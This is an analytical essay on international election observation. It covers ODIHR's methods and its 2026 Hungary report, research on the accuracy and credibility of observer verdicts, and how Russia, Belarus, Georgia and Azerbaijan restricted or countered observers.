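The percentages can still show which breaches were common in the places observers visited, and if 40 percent of visits go badly, neither random error nor the shortness of the visits can explain it. But the percentages cannot show how many votes were affected or whether the announced result is correct. Researchers have used other evidence to test how often observers are right, with mixed results.

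### The statement and the final report

The three observer delegations presented a joint statement on 13 April, the day after the vote. They found that voters had a genuine choice, turnout was a record and officials ran the election professionally, but that there was "no level playing field" because the ruling party benefited from "systemic advantages that blurred the line between state and party". The delegations warned that their final assessment would depend partly on the rest of the count and on how the authorities handled complaints. By then, Orbán had conceded defeat. Tisza won 53.2 percent of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, according to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026).

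ODIHR compares each part of an election with the commitments that OSCE states have made, which Lenarčič sums up in the handbook as "universal, equal, fair, secret, free, transparent and accountable". An election can meet some of these and fail others, so ODIHR avoids the phrase "free and fair". In Hungary, for example, the opposition campaigned freely and won easily, but on unequal terms, and a single verdict would have had to leave out one of these facts. Tisza's victory shows that the unequal conditions were not enough to save the incumbent, but it doesn't refute the finding that they existed.

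However, a list of mixed findings is easier to quote selectively than a single verdict. A minister can repeat the 99 percent figure and leave out the sentence about the playing field.

ODIHR published its final report on 30 November, more than seven months after the vote. It kept the main conclusions of the April statement. Its key recommendations to Hungary were to:

- review the constitutional and legal framework, with genuine public consultation
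- have an independent body draw constituency boundaries, so that votes carry equal weight
- remove restrictions on the electoral rights of people with intellectual and psychosocial disabilities, and distinctions based on marital status
- explicitly ban the use of state resources in campaigns and separate government activity from party activity
- strengthen women's participation and representation in politics
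- require special bank accounts for campaigns and detailed financial reports, including some before election day
- promote a more diverse media market and make media ownership transparent
- set rules for balanced election coverage and ensure independent oversight of the media
- examine election complaints on their substance and give consistent reasons for decisions
- allow citizens to observe every stage of an election

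Several of these recommendations repeat earlier advice. In March, ODIHR had noted that its previous recommendations remained largely unaddressed, including those on state resources and domestic observers. The new recommendations went to a different government, Magyar's Tisza government, whose two-thirds majority lets it change the constitution and the constituency boundaries without other parties' votes. It also inherited weak rules on state resources that could help it at the next election, so following ODIHR's advice would mean giving up some of its own advantages.

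### Rules meant to earn trust

ODIHR has published its method since 1996, when it issued the first edition of its handbook at the states' request. The sixth edition, from 2010, is still the one it offers. A government that feels badly treated can use the handbook to check whether the mission followed its own procedures. A real drawback is that a dishonest government can also learn what observers will look at, but ODIHR would find it much harder to answer accusations of bias if it kept its criteria secret.

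Mixing nationalities serves a similar purpose. The two observers in each pair come from different countries and fill in the form together, so neither can easily record a version that suits only their own government. In Hungary, the core team and long-term observers came from 26 states. However, the participating States provide most of the observers, so the mix depends on which of them volunteer people and pay for them.

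Observers also sign a code of conduct that requires them to stay politically neutral, obey the law and the instructions of election officials, and not obstruct the process. They must base their conclusions on evidence and leave public comment to the mission's leaders until the mission has published its statement. Fry wrote that she and her colleagues were "merely taking notes to ensure compliance", and gave her own opinion after the vote.

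The code accompanies the Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, which more than 20 organisations helped to draft and launched at the United Nations in October 2005. The Declaration requires missions to be independent, disclose their funding and exclude people with conflicts of interest. ACE Project's *The Structure of International Election Observation Missions* quotes the requirement that a mission be "of sufficient size" and last long enough to assess every critical part of the process. A group that sends a smaller, specialised mission must say publicly that its conclusions are limited. The Declaration also requires the host to let observers move freely, see all stages of the election and publish their findings. An organisation should stay away if its presence is likely to make a clearly undemocratic election look legitimate.

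The 2005 Declaration now has 54 endorsing organisations, including ODIHR (2025). They reaffirmed it at a meeting in Geneva in December 2025, where they also discussed problems that have become more pressing since 2005, including online disinformation and shrinking budgets. UN Geneva (2025) published their joint statement, in which they recall that the UN General Assembly has expressed appreciation for the Declaration.

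No authority checks whether endorsers of the Declaration keep their promises, and governments are free to admit groups that have not endorsed it. Hungary accredited 860 international observers in 2026, from well-established organisations but also from several groups that had not endorsed the Declaration and had no proven record of observing elections. Hungarian law gave them all the same right to observe every stage of the election.

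## How accurate are observers' verdicts, and who believes them?

Researchers seldom know how much cheating took place at an election, so they have to assess an observer's report by comparing it with other judgments of the same election. For years nobody did this systematically. Kelley was the first person to request the OSCE's reports on post-communist elections of the early 1990s, according to a profile by Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy (2012).

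### ODIHR's reports and the experts' scores

In *Bias in the eye of beholder?*, Mochtak, Drnovsky and Lesschaeve (2022) compared 303 final observer reports on elections between 1995 and 2020 with ratings from V-Dem, a research project that asks country experts to score political institutions. They scored the reports using wordscores, a method that places a text on a scale according to its vocabulary.

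1. They read the reports and picked out ten of the most favourable and ten of the most critical. They gave the favourable ones a score of 10 and the critical ones a score of 1.
2. A program took one report from each group and scored every word by where it was more common. Suppose "transparent" appears 30 times per 10,000 words in the favourable report and 10 times in the critical one. Its score is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75. If "intimidation" appears twice in the first and 18 times in the second, its score is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.
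3. Every other report received the average score of the words in it.
4. The program repeated this for 100 pairs of reports, because the results from any single pair were unstable.

The researchers first removed the names of people and places, so that mentioning Minsk, for example, could not lower a report's score. A word that is equally common in both reports scores 5.5. Election reports share most of their vocabulary, so their scores lie close to 5.5 and differ only slightly.

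The scores nevertheless followed the experts' ratings closely. V-Dem's ratings accounted for between 61 and 64 percent of the variation in them, depending on whether the researchers fitted a straight line or a curve. The average gap between a report's score and the score its V-Dem rating would predict was 0.06. It shrank by about 0.0015 a year, which implies a gap of roughly 0.08 in 1995 and 0.04 in 2020. Mochtak and his co-authors credit better observation methods for the improvement. But the year of the election explains only about 5 percent of the variation in the gap, so a recent report's score can still be far from the predicted one.

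A more serious problem is that the experts may have read the reports. If they had, V-Dem's ratings would partly repeat ODIHR's own judgments, and the growing agreement might only mean that more experts were reading ODIHR. The researchers accept this possibility, but reply that an expert's overall rating draws on many sources, and that experts went on rating elections in Russia, Belarus and Azerbaijan critically when the OSCE had not observed them. This shows that experts can rate elections without ODIHR's reports, though they may still rely on them when they exist. The results were much the same with two other democracy indexes, but their compilers can read ODIHR's reports too.

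### Milder reports on Russia and its allies

Since the early 2000s, Russia and several other post-Soviet states have accused the OSCE of judging them too harshly, and in 2004 nine presidents issued a joint declaration against its "double standards". Mochtak and colleagues tested the accusation on the states that supported the Astana Appeal, one of the group's later declarations, counting Ukraine as a member only until 2013.

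Before the researchers controlled for other factors, the reports on these states were neither harsher nor milder than the experts' ratings predicted. After they controlled for factors including wealth, trade, foreign aid, the size of the mission and the type of election, the reports were milder by 0.029 points, with a margin of error that puts the figure between about 0.01 and 0.05. The 0.029-point difference is around half the average gap between a report and its predicted score, and much smaller than the 0.077-point difference between parliamentary and presidential elections.

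The researchers call this a pushback effect. In their view, years of pressure from Russia and its partners put ODIHR on the defensive, and it toned down its criticism to avoid changes to how it observes elections. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern of scores and did not study how the reports were drafted. They mention another possibility, that these governments found ways of cheating that observers were slow to notice. The experts may also have marked Russia down for repression that had little to do with the conduct of a particular vote.

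The mildness appears only after the controls are added, so the choice of controls matters. Larger missions tend to write harsher reports, probably because they see more. If a government keeps a mission small to get a milder report, controlling for mission size removes part of the effect of that pressure. Russia's complaint fails with or without the controls, since neither calculation shows ODIHR being too harsh. Drnovsky has observed elections for ODIHR, which may have influenced the paper's mostly favorable view of its reports, although the paper's main criticism is also of ODIHR.

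If the experts did copy from ODIHR, they would have copied its mildness too, and the true difference would be larger than 0.029. So the weakness of the benchmark casts more doubt on the general agreement than on the finding about Russia.

### Why observers endorse bad elections

Most of the evidence on organisations other than ODIHR comes from Kelley. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Kelley 2012) uses data on 1,324 national elections between 1975 and 2004, about a third of which had observers. Her team coded more than 40,000 pages of observers' documents, along with the US State Department's human rights reports, which also covered elections without observers.

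She found many cases of observers being too lenient and no evidence that any organisation had invented fraud, so she treats the most critical verdict as usually the most credible when observers disagree, which they do quite often. After Zimbabwe's 2002 presidential election, for example, the Commonwealth was highly critical, while the Economic Community of West African States praised the vote. Going by the strictest verdict on each election, observers found moderate or serious problems in more than half of the elections they attended and judged more than a fifth unacceptable.

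Kelley (2009) analyzed 591 missions in an earlier study, *D-Minus Elections*. Even after she allowed for irregularities in the elections, observers' endorsements were associated with the interests of their member states or donors, and with their worries about violence.

Some of these pressures come from the organisation's own members. Kelley found that regional organisations with more undemocratic members were the least neutral. Smaller non-governmental groups criticised more freely, but they have less money, have less influence over governments and depend on donors. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Election Monitoring* gives an example from Kenya in 2007, when the International Republican Institute, an American group, wanted to publish its own count of the result. The institute ran into trouble because the local US embassy disliked the figures.

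Observers can also have a stake in an election's success. The OSCE both supervised and judged Bosnia and Herzegovina's 1996 election, the first after the war. Kelley cites this as a conflict of interest, since an organisation that has spent heavily on an election needs to show that it achieved something. Observers may also want to encourage a country that is improving. In 1992 the International Republican Institute followed a critical report on Kenya with a statement calling the election "a significant step" towards democracy.

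Kelley includes the OSCE among the eight organisations she rates as high quality. To earn the rating, an organisation had to criticise at least half of the highly problematic elections it observed. This standard is lenient, because an organisation could meet it while staying quiet about nearly half of the worst cases. Kelley identified the problematic elections using the views of other observers and the State Department, so the rating may favour organisations that see elections much as Washington does.

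Observers continued to give lenient verdicts after the period her data cover. In 2017 international observers cautiously endorsed Kenya's presidential election, and the country's Supreme Court then annulled it. According to *Double standards*, a study of observers in sub-Saharan Africa, the judges ruled that the process had not been transparent or verifiable enough, but they did not allege fraud. The observers had missed, or played down, a failing the court thought serious enough to overturn the result.

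### Whom voters and officials believe

An accurate report may still fail to persuade people in the country. Sarah Bush and Lauren Prather tested this in Tunisia for *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility* (2017). Interviewers questioned about 1,000 people in the week after the October 2014 parliamentary election, the country's first democratic one after the 2011 revolution. They rolled dice to decide whether each person would hear favourable findings from observers, critical findings or nothing about observers. Both kinds of findings were genuine, since the observers had praised the election but criticised campaign finance and reported allegations of vote buying.

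The researchers measured trust in the election on a scale from 1 to 4. People who heard the favourable findings averaged 0.1 points higher than people who heard the critical ones. If the findings had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 percent of the time. By comparison, people who had voted for the winning party, Nidaa Tounes, averaged about 0.5 points higher than everyone else.

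Critical findings had a clear effect on only one group, voters for Ennahda, the main losing party, whose trust fell by 0.38 points. The observers may have confirmed doubts these voters already had, or the voters may have welcomed criticism of an election their party had lost. The experiment could not distinguish these explanations. The researchers also examined four groups of voters and non-voters, which made it more likely that they would find an effect in one by chance.

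Only 34 percent of the people interviewed said they had heard anything in the news about the observers' conclusions. Most voters would probably not have known what the observers thought if a researcher had not read them the findings.

After the presidential election that December, Bush and Prather ran a second experiment to find out whether it matters who the observers are (*Who's There?*, 2018). Interviewers told people about the work of observers from the African Union, the Arab League, the European Union, Tunisia or the United States. Hearing about observers did not change trust on average, but it increased trust when people thought the observers could detect fraud and did not favour a candidate. The Arab League's observers increased it the most.

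The Arab League had a poor reputation abroad, where critics complained that it organised missions ad hoc and had no standard method. Bush and Prather suggest that Tunisians judged it differently because Arab observers shared their language and religion and would understand the country. The League's members also disagreed too much to back one candidate. The researchers randomised which observers people heard about but could not randomise what people thought of them, so this explanation is less certain than the result.

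ODIHR's published handbook and mixed teams may therefore impress diplomats more than voters. Voters can think that a careless observer from a neighboring country knows their country better than a rigorous observer from farther away. If voters trust low-quality monitors, who are neither willing nor able to report fraud, an incumbent has a reason to invite them.

A government that counters a critical observer report may sway foreign officials more easily than voters. *Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt, draft of March 2026) presented an imaginary disputed election in Kenya to about 1,000 Kenyans and about 200 current and former American foreign policy officials. A critical report from observers lowered both groups' opinion of the election. Some participants then learned that the government had attacked the observers, or that a low-quality monitor had approved the vote. Neither response improved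 Kenyans' opinion of the election on average, but both partly restored the Americans'. Approval from a low-quality monitor worked better for the government, because attacks on observers also provoked a backlash in the policies the officials recommended.

This is awkward for Hyde's explanation of why governments invite observers, which relies on foreign governments rewarding good reports and punishing bad ones. Their officials were the ones who wavered. However, the election was invented, and officials dealing with a real one could ask their embassy.

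### The disputed count in Bolivia

Kelley's finding that observers did not invent fraud covers elections up to 2004. The best-known dispute over a possible false alarm came later and involved the Organization of American States (OAS), another of the organisations she rated as high quality. The OAS observed Bolivia's 2019 presidential election and alleged serious irregularities in the count. Özkaraca and Pratt recount how the allegations helped the opposition discredit President Evo Morales and contributed to his removal from office. In 2020 the researchers Curiel and Williams questioned whether the evidence supported the allegations.

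Much of the statistical argument was about votes counted late. An incumbent's lead can grow towards the end of a count for innocent reasons, even though the growth looks suspicious. Suppose a candidate needs a lead of ten points to avoid a second round and is eight points ahead with 80 percent of the votes counted. The remaining 20 percent come from remote villages, where the candidate leads by 20 points. The final lead is then 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 20 = 10.4 points, without any fraud. To find out whether a late shift is suspicious, observers have to compare the late polling stations with similar ones that reported earlier.

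The OAS stood by its findings and pointed to evidence that did not depend on the trend in the count, including irregularities in tally sheets and computer systems. If that evidence is sound, the critics have weakened one argument for fraud without showing that the count was honest. But the OAS had made its allegations while Bolivians were still arguing over who had won, and the critique came only after Morales had resigned.

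Many of a monitor's fraud alarms can be false even if it seldom makes mistakes. Suppose fraud decides 10 of 100 elections, and a monitor detects it in eight of them. If the monitor also wrongly raises the alarm in 5 percent of the 90 honest elections, it will produce an average of 4.5 false alarms, more than a third of its total. This share rises as fraud becomes rarer, so an alarm from the same statistical test deserves less trust in a country where most elections are honest.

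### When violence follows a condemnation

Accurate criticism from observers can also do harm. In *The Risks of Election Observation*, a study of 38 countries in sub-Saharan Africa since 1990, von Borzyskowski (2019) found that violence was significantly more likely after elections that international observers condemned. She argues that criticism from a reputable organisation makes the losers' complaint look legitimate and gives their supporters something to rally around. Bush and Prather cite a similar result from Ursula Daxecker (2012), who found more violence after elections with widespread fraud that observers had criticised.

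It is hard to tell how much of this violence the criticism caused. Observers mostly condemn elections with a lot of cheating, and people who saw the cheating may have protested anyway. Bush and Prather add that protesters might respond to a critical report because they expect foreign support, even if they learn nothing new about the election from it. Their experiment offers some support for von Borzyskowski's explanation, since the losing party's voters were the ones who reacted to criticism. But those voters only told a survey that they had less trust, which doesn't show that criticism would lead them to violence.

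Observers who fear violence have a reason to soften their reports, and Kelley's data suggest that some do. The risk is that incumbents will notice, and that a government able to make credible threats of unrest will get a milder report than a peaceful one that cheated just as much. Softening may not keep the peace either, because the opposition can see a softened report as proof that foreigners are on the government's side.

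In violent settings, Kelley thinks organisations should instead consider quieter help with running the election, without publicly judging whether it was valid. She also proposes that observers agree to wait a fixed number of hours after the polls close before they comment, since competition for attention leads some of them to announce a verdict before officials have finished counting. Waiting has few drawbacks and would have given analysts in a case like Bolivia's some time to check the late votes. Staying silent has a greater drawback, because Kelley also argues that politicians have no reason to change unless they fear criticism. A mission that chooses silence would have to announce this before the vote, because if it decided only after seeing the fraud, the incumbent could present its silence as approval.

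## How did Russia, Belarus and Georgia keep observers out?

An incumbent who fears a critical report from ODIHR can try to keep its observers out of the country. Russia first did this in 2007 by delaying visas. In 2021 it capped the number of observers at a level ODIHR would not accept, and since 2024 it has not invited ODIHR to its nationwide elections. Belarus and Georgia have used similar means.

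### Delayed visas in 2007 and 2008

The OSCE counted more than 500 international observers from 42 countries at Russia's December 2003 election to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament. Before the next Duma election, due on 2 December 2007, ODIHR waited two months for an invitation while Russian officials assured it that one was coming, its spokeswoman complained in RFE/RL's *Blaming Moscow, OSCE Says It Won't Monitor Russian Vote* (2007). The invitation limited both the number of observers and the length of their stay.

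ODIHR tried to work within these limits. According to ODIHR (2007), it asked to send 20 experts on 7 November and 50 more observers on 15 November, but Russia kept denying the visas. ODIHR cancelled the mission on 16 November.

VOA Bangla's *OSCE Cancels Plans to Monitor Russian Elections* reported that Igor Borisov, a member of Russia's Central Election Commission, defended the limits by arguing that observers did not need to see the early stages of an election. After the cancellation, according to the Human Rights House Foundation, the Foreign Ministry said that ODIHR was free to stay away and that its absence was no great tragedy. Putin, however, blamed the United States for the cancellation and accused the OSCE of trying to make the election look illegitimate.

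Russia left even less time before the presidential election of 2 March 2008. ODIHR wanted to visit in December to plan its mission, and Russia refused. Vladimir Churov, who chaired the election commission, signed the invitations on 28 January, 34 days before the vote. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *RUSSIA REINFORCES RESTRICTIONS ON OSCE/ODIHR AHEAD OF PRESIDENTIAL ELECTION*, he signed them in front of television cameras but didn't mention that they restricted how observers could follow the voting and publish their first assessment. RFE/RL reported that observers could arrive from 20 February, which would have given them 11 days before the vote. By comparison, ODIHR's mission to Hungary in 2026 had more than six weeks.

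ODIHR replied with the minimum conditions it needed to do useful work. The commission rejected them and Russia denied visas to the advance team, so ODIHR cancelled again on 7 February. Its director, Christian Strohal, pointed out in ODIHR's (2008) announcement that his observers had already missed the registration of candidates and part of the campaign.

Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said of ODIHR's conditions that "self-respecting countries do not accept ultimatums", DW reported. He also thought it unnecessary for observers to arrive a month early. His ministry claimed in RIA Novosti's *Russia says OSCE sought to boycott presidential polls from start* (2008) that ODIHR had rejected a compromise and had always meant to boycott the election. That is hard to believe, because ODIHR had applied for visas under Russia's own limits three months earlier. ODIHR also noted that it had met no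 such restrictions in Uzbekistan, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia or Georgia.

### The cap of 2021

ODIHR then observed Russia's next four nationwide elections, the Duma votes of 2011 and 2016 and the presidential votes of 2012 and 2018. Russia could evidently admit ODIHR's observers when it chose to, so legal or practical obstacles are a poor explanation for the earlier refusals.

For the Duma election of 17 to 19 September 2021, Russia allowed a needs assessment mission in May and June and sent an invitation on 23 June. The mission recommended 80 long-term and 420 short-term observers. Russia then limited ODIHR to 50 people and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly to 10, citing the coronavirus pandemic. On 4 August both declined to send observers. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *No OSCE observers for Russian parliamentary elections following major limitations* (2021) argues that no Russian entry or travel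 rule at the time prevented a full observation mission. At least one of the two institutions had observed every Duma election since 1993, including in 2007, when ODIHR did not.

Russia answered the next day in the OSCE's Permanent Council. Its ambassador, Alexander Lukashevich (2021), in *On the refusal of the OSCE Office for Democratic Institutions*, made the fullest case that any government has made against ODIHR over these cancellations:

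- Russia had sent its invitation almost three months before the vote, and paragraph 8 of the Copenhagen Document obliges states to admit observers only "to the extent permitted by law".
- The limit applied to all foreign observers, and ODIHR's quota was the largest of any international organisation.
- The participating States had never approved ODIHR's method, so they had no duty to follow it.
- ODIHR had managed with less elsewhere. It sent between seven and ten people to elections in Poland, Serbia, North Macedonia and Romania in 2020, and fewer than 50 to the United States.

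Lukashevich is right that paragraph 8 sets no minimum number of observers. But he also claimed that the states' only agreed obligation was to invite them. He overlooked the ODIHR mandate of 1994, in which the states asked the office to play an enhanced role "before, during and after elections", and their promise at Istanbul to follow up its recommendations. The states could hardly expect ODIHR to do this work if each host could limit it as it liked. Russia wanted the states to approve a common method by consensus, which would have let any state block a method that might embarrass it.

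His comparison with other countries is harder to answer. ODIHR normally sends a small mission where it expects few problems at polling stations, and Russia was not such a case. But he pointed out that in 2020 it had left out short-term observers in Moldova, Georgia and Ukraine because of the pandemic and still published final reports. The best reply is that ODIHR made those reductions itself. Matteo Mecacci, then ODIHR's director, defended the cancellation on the same ground, that observers must be able to decide for themselves how many people they need. Courtney Austrian (2021), in *Protecting the Integrity of OSCE’s Election Observation Methodology*, supported him on behalf of the United States.

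Konstantin Kosachev, a deputy speaker of Russia's upper house, played down the absence of OSCE observers. He said in TASS's *OSCE observer mission cannot determine legitimacy of Russian election* (2021) that their presence or absence could not determine whether the election was legitimate.

### No invitation, and a record number of observers

Russia did not invite ODIHR to observe the 2024 presidential election. ODIHR tried to arrange a needs assessment mission before the Duma election of 18 to 20 September 2026 but received no substantive reply, according to its *Russian Federation continues to violate international commitments in a worrying pattern* (2026). On 6 August, ODIHR announced that this would be the third nationwide election in a row that the OSCE could not observe.

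This time Maria Zakharova, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman, said that Russia had left ODIHR out because of its "double standards". Russia did not mention a pandemic or a timetable. According to TASS's *OSCE/ODIHR not invited to monitor State Duma elections* (2026), she added that Russia had fully met the Copenhagen commitments by inviting other organisations and some OSCE countries. The Copenhagen text does not name ODIHR, which did not yet exist. But it promises access to observers from "any other" participating State that wishes to send them, so inviting only some OSCE countries does not meet that commitment. Russia also made the Istanbul promise of 1999, which does name ODIHR.

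Russia still wanted foreign observers. Ella Pamfilova, who now chairs the election commission, announced a record 1,126 international observers and experts from 133 countries, up from 1,115 from 129 countries in 2024 (Mamrov, 2026, *Глава ЦИК озвучила число иностранных наблюдателей на выборах в Госдуму*). She presented the record as an answer to ODIHR's criticism. On the first of the three voting days, RIA Novosti Crimea's *В Россию на выборы приехало рекордное количество международных наблюдателей* (2026) reported that observers from Myanmar, Pakistan, Malawi and the Maldives thought highly of the electronic voting system.

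*Хто став “міжнародними спостерігачами” на псевдовиборах до Держдуми РФ*, by the Ukrainian outlet Vilne Radio, identifies one of the observers as Thomas Röper, whom Russian media introduced as an expert from Germany. He lives in St Petersburg, writes a German-language blog and has been under EU sanctions since May 2025. In occupied Donetsk, local media did not name most of the visiting experts or the organisations they came from.

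These invitations were part of a longer plan. In January 2026 the ruling party, United Russia, announced its own "network of professional international observers" and dismissed ODIHR as provocative. EPDE, a European network of citizen observer groups, reports in *Putin's Party to Institutionalize Fake Election Observation Ahead of 2026 Duma "Elections"* (2026) that the party was arranging the first deal with a Serbian party. Such observers can tell a Russian audience that foreigners approved the vote, but because their host picks them, their approval is very weak evidence that the vote was fair.

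### Belarus and Georgia

Belarus kept ODIHR out by not inviting it in time, rather than by capping its missions or bargaining over dates. ODIHR began talks with the authorities in October 2023 about a needs assessment mission for the parliamentary election of 25 February 2024, but was not invited. Pozirk's *OSCE denounces Minsk’s decision not to invite its observers* notes that the lack of a timely invitation had already kept ODIHR away from the 2020 presidential election.

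The same thing happened before the presidential election of January 2025. The previous September, the foreign minister, Maksim Ryzhankou, had said that inviting ODIHR would have no practical benefit because its monitors arrive with instructions on "what to look at and how". The objection is odd, since any systematic observer needs such instructions, and ODIHR publishes its own. According to Pozirk's *OSCE deplores Belarus’ decision not to invite its observers*, the government expected flattering assessments from the Commonwealth of Independent States and other groupings that include Russia.

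Georgia had a much better record of inviting observers. ODIHR told journalists that Georgia had invited it to every round of local elections since 2002, and that it had missed only the 2014 round, for lack of money. But in June 2025, Prime Minister Irakli Kobakhidze said it was "unnecessary" to "burden" ODIHR with the local elections of 4 October, because such missions were for exceptional cases. *ODIHR Regrets Georgia's Decision Not to Invite Election Observers* (Mchedlidze, 2025) notes that, that summer, six opposition figures were in jail for refusing to take part in a parliamentary commission run by the ruling party, Georgian Dream, and eight opposition parties had announced a boycott.

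The government later changed its mind and invited ODIHR shortly before the vote. ODIHR prefers an invitation four to six months ahead. Its director, Maria Telalian, replied that the late invitation made effective observation impossible, as InterPressNews' *The Director of OSCE/ODIHR* reported.

Georgia broke a weaker promise than Russia or Belarus did, because for local elections the Copenhagen Document only asks states to "endeavour" to give observers access. Its late invitation also made criticism easier to deflect, because it could say that ODIHR had declined, whereas a government that sends no invitation has to defend its own decision. Russia also blamed ODIHR in 2021, when Lukashevich argued that ODIHR and the Parliamentary Assembly had "decided themselves not to participate" and that their comments on the election should therefore not be treated as credible.

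### A restricted mission or none?

ODIHR's response to limits on observer numbers has varied. In 2007 it was ready to observe with 70 people, in 2008 it offered to negotiate a minimum, and in 2021 it refused to observe with 50. It also turned down a capped mission to Azerbaijan in 2015.

The main reason to refuse a small mission is that it can miss fraud and still make the election look properly observed. Suppose ODIHR had accepted 50 places in 2021 and used 15 of them for a core team, as it did in Hungary. The other 35 people would make 17 pairs, each able to watch one count. If officials falsified the count in one polling station out of ten and the pairs chose stations at random, the chance that no pair sees a false count is 0.9¹⁷, or about one in six. The 17 pairs would see fewer than two false counts on average. The 210 pairs that ODIHR wanted would see 21 on average and would almost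 certainly see at least one.

An incumbent who sets the size of the mission can therefore keep the risk of getting caught low enough that inviting observers is worthwhile, as in the worked example based on Hyde's theory.

Accepting a cap would also set a precedent. Every participating State can read ODIHR's reports on the others, and a government that learned Russia had negotiated its mission down to 50 observers would ask for the same. In 2007 the Carter Center, which also observes elections, supported ODIHR's decision to stay away, partly because Russia's limits seemed to match its proposals for restricting all ODIHR missions.

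But ODIHR gets much of its best evidence from small teams. In Hungary, the core team and long-term observers, 33 people in all, produced the findings on the election commission and the media. Fifty people in Russia could have done much of this work and said plainly, as the 2005 Declaration of Principles requires, that they were not assessing the voting or the count. PACE did something similar in 2021, when it sent an assessment mission of five people, according to *2021*, a page on the Fake Observers website.

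Declining to observe also lets other observers take ODIHR's place. Lukashevich predicted that other foreign observers would do so eagerly. After a cancellation in 2008, Ilkka Kanerva, then Finland's foreign minister and the OSCE's chair, said in a statement (OSCE, 2008) that he could not be satisfied when "constructive efforts on both sides" had failed to produce terms for credible observation.

ODIHR's refusal of Russia's 50 places in 2021 was reasonable, mainly because of the precedent, and because Russia had citizen observers who could monitor the election instead. Russian Election Monitor's *Russian elections again without OSCE observation* counted Golos and several smaller groups as the only independent sources of information on that year's election. By 2026 Golos had dissolved under pressure from the authorities. If Russia offered ODIHR 50 places again now, ODIHR would have a stronger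 case for accepting, because far fewer people inside the country could do the work instead.

### What ODIHR does from outside

ODIHR does not judge an election when the government shuts it out. It told Georgia that it "does not comment on elections it does not observe" but would continue to monitor democratic governance, fundamental rights and the rule of law there. It made similar promises about Belarus and Russia.

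ODIHR can still say a good deal from Warsaw about the conditions for an election. In August 2026, ODIHR and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly said that Russia had changed its laws since 2021 to stop people it labels foreign agents from standing, to limit campaign financing further and to restrict whom parties can appoint as representatives at polling stations. They also said that any vote in occupied parts of Ukraine would be invalid under international law. All of this can be established from published laws and public events, but ODIHR cannot learn from Warsaw how officials counted the ballots.

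Other groups recorded some of what happened. Russian Election Monitor's *Statement on the Russian election 2026* (2026) reports that parties put forward 27 percent fewer candidate lists than five years earlier, and that the Supreme Court struck off the candidate list of Yabloko, the only party on the federal ballot that openly opposed the war. One monitoring project counted 74 cases of people being pressured to vote, and an online map of violations collected about 217 reports of coercion and administrative abuse. These reports show that coercion took place in many institutions, but not how common it was, because they come from people willing to report it.

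### Did exclusion cost these governments anything?

The first refusals had few consequences for Russia. ODIHR came back in 2011 without any apparent concession from the government, and PACE still sent its small mission in 2021. ODIHR issued statements of regret about Belarus and Georgia, and in Georgia's case added that it hoped to continue its long-standing cooperation.

The reaction was much stronger in 2026. The day after the election, the European Union criticised Russia for not inviting OSCE observers and said it would impose sanctions on those responsible for undermining free elections, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *EU condemns elections to Russian State Duma in occupied Ukrainian territories* (2026). On 30 September, PACE, which has about 300 members, voted 59 to 0 to declare that the new Duma was not a legitimate representative body, as a Ukrainian delegate reported in UNN's *Elections”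 did not meet the conditions for being free*.

On 8 October the European Parliament also refused to recognise the Duma, by 482 votes to 41 with 39 abstentions. According to Meduza's *‘A complete sham’* (2026), it asked EU countries to end official contacts with Russian lawmakers. The Brussels Times' *MEPs reject Russian elections, condemn fear-driven ballot and occupied-region votes* reports that the Parliament also called for sanctions on members of the election commission.

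All three bodies would probably have rejected the election even if Russia had invited ODIHR. The European Parliament mentioned the absence of credible observers alongside the lack of real opposition candidates and free media, and all three bodies condemned the voting in occupied Ukraine.

The change in Russia's behaviour partly fits Hyde's prediction about shrinking rewards. In 2021 Russia was still a member of the Council of Europe, and it invited ODIHR on time and gave a medical reason for the cap on observers. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia was under heavy sanctions and had left the Council, so it had little more to lose by not inviting ODIHR, and it stopped sending invitations. But Hyde's prediction does not explain why Russia delayed observers' visas in 2007, when its relations with the West were far better.

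## How did Azerbaijan and others discredit observers' findings?

Azerbaijan has usually let ODIHR observe its elections, but it has also invited other foreign observers, who often praised what ODIHR criticised. In 1998 and 2000 it hosted a few Western missions. In 2003 it began to invite the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a grouping of former Soviet republics that includes Russia, and by 2013 more than 20 groups were observing, according to *Competing Verdicts* (Morrison, Savun and colleagues, 2023).

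### Two verdicts on the 2013 election

President Ilham Aliyev, in office since 2003, won a third term on 9 October 2013 with 84.5 percent of the vote, after a 2009 referendum had removed the two-term limit. Observers from ODIHR and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly reported clear signs of ballot-box stuffing in 37 polling stations. In 15 counts they reported manipulation of voter lists, results or protocols, including officials reassigning votes to another candidate. They rated 58 percent of the counts they watched as bad or very bad, whereas observers in Hungary in 2026 rated 3 of 122 counts negatively. Tana de Zulueta of ODIHR concluded that the process had "fallen well short of OSCE commitments in most areas".

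The next day, delegations from PACE and the European Parliament held a separate press conference. Their joint statement, PACE's *Presidential election in Azerbaijan* (2013), described "a free, fair and transparent electoral process" around election day. They added that freedom of expression "remains a serious concern" and that the opposition had had a reduced opportunity.

PACE's parliamentarians had seen some of the same problems. Their delegation was in Baku for four days and split into 18 teams on election day. Its report, *Observation of the presidential election in Azerbaijan (9 October 2013)* (Walter, 2013), describes voters who wanted written proof of voting to show their employers, and counts that did not follow the rules. In one constituency, a protocol gave the president 100 percent of the votes, and officials explained that it came from a military unit. If each team had watched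 one count and the OSCE's percentage had applied, about ten of the 18 counts would have gone badly.

The delegations drew a different conclusion partly because they had a different idea of their job. In their statement, they said they "did not come to Azerbaijan to give lessons" but to encourage a transition to democracy. They also noted that the election fell at a crucial moment for relations with the European Union, less than two months before a summit in Vilnius. Encouraging a country that is improving is a legitimate aim for a diplomat, but "free and fair" is a judgment about the quality of an election, and the delegations made it after saying that they had not come to measure that quality.

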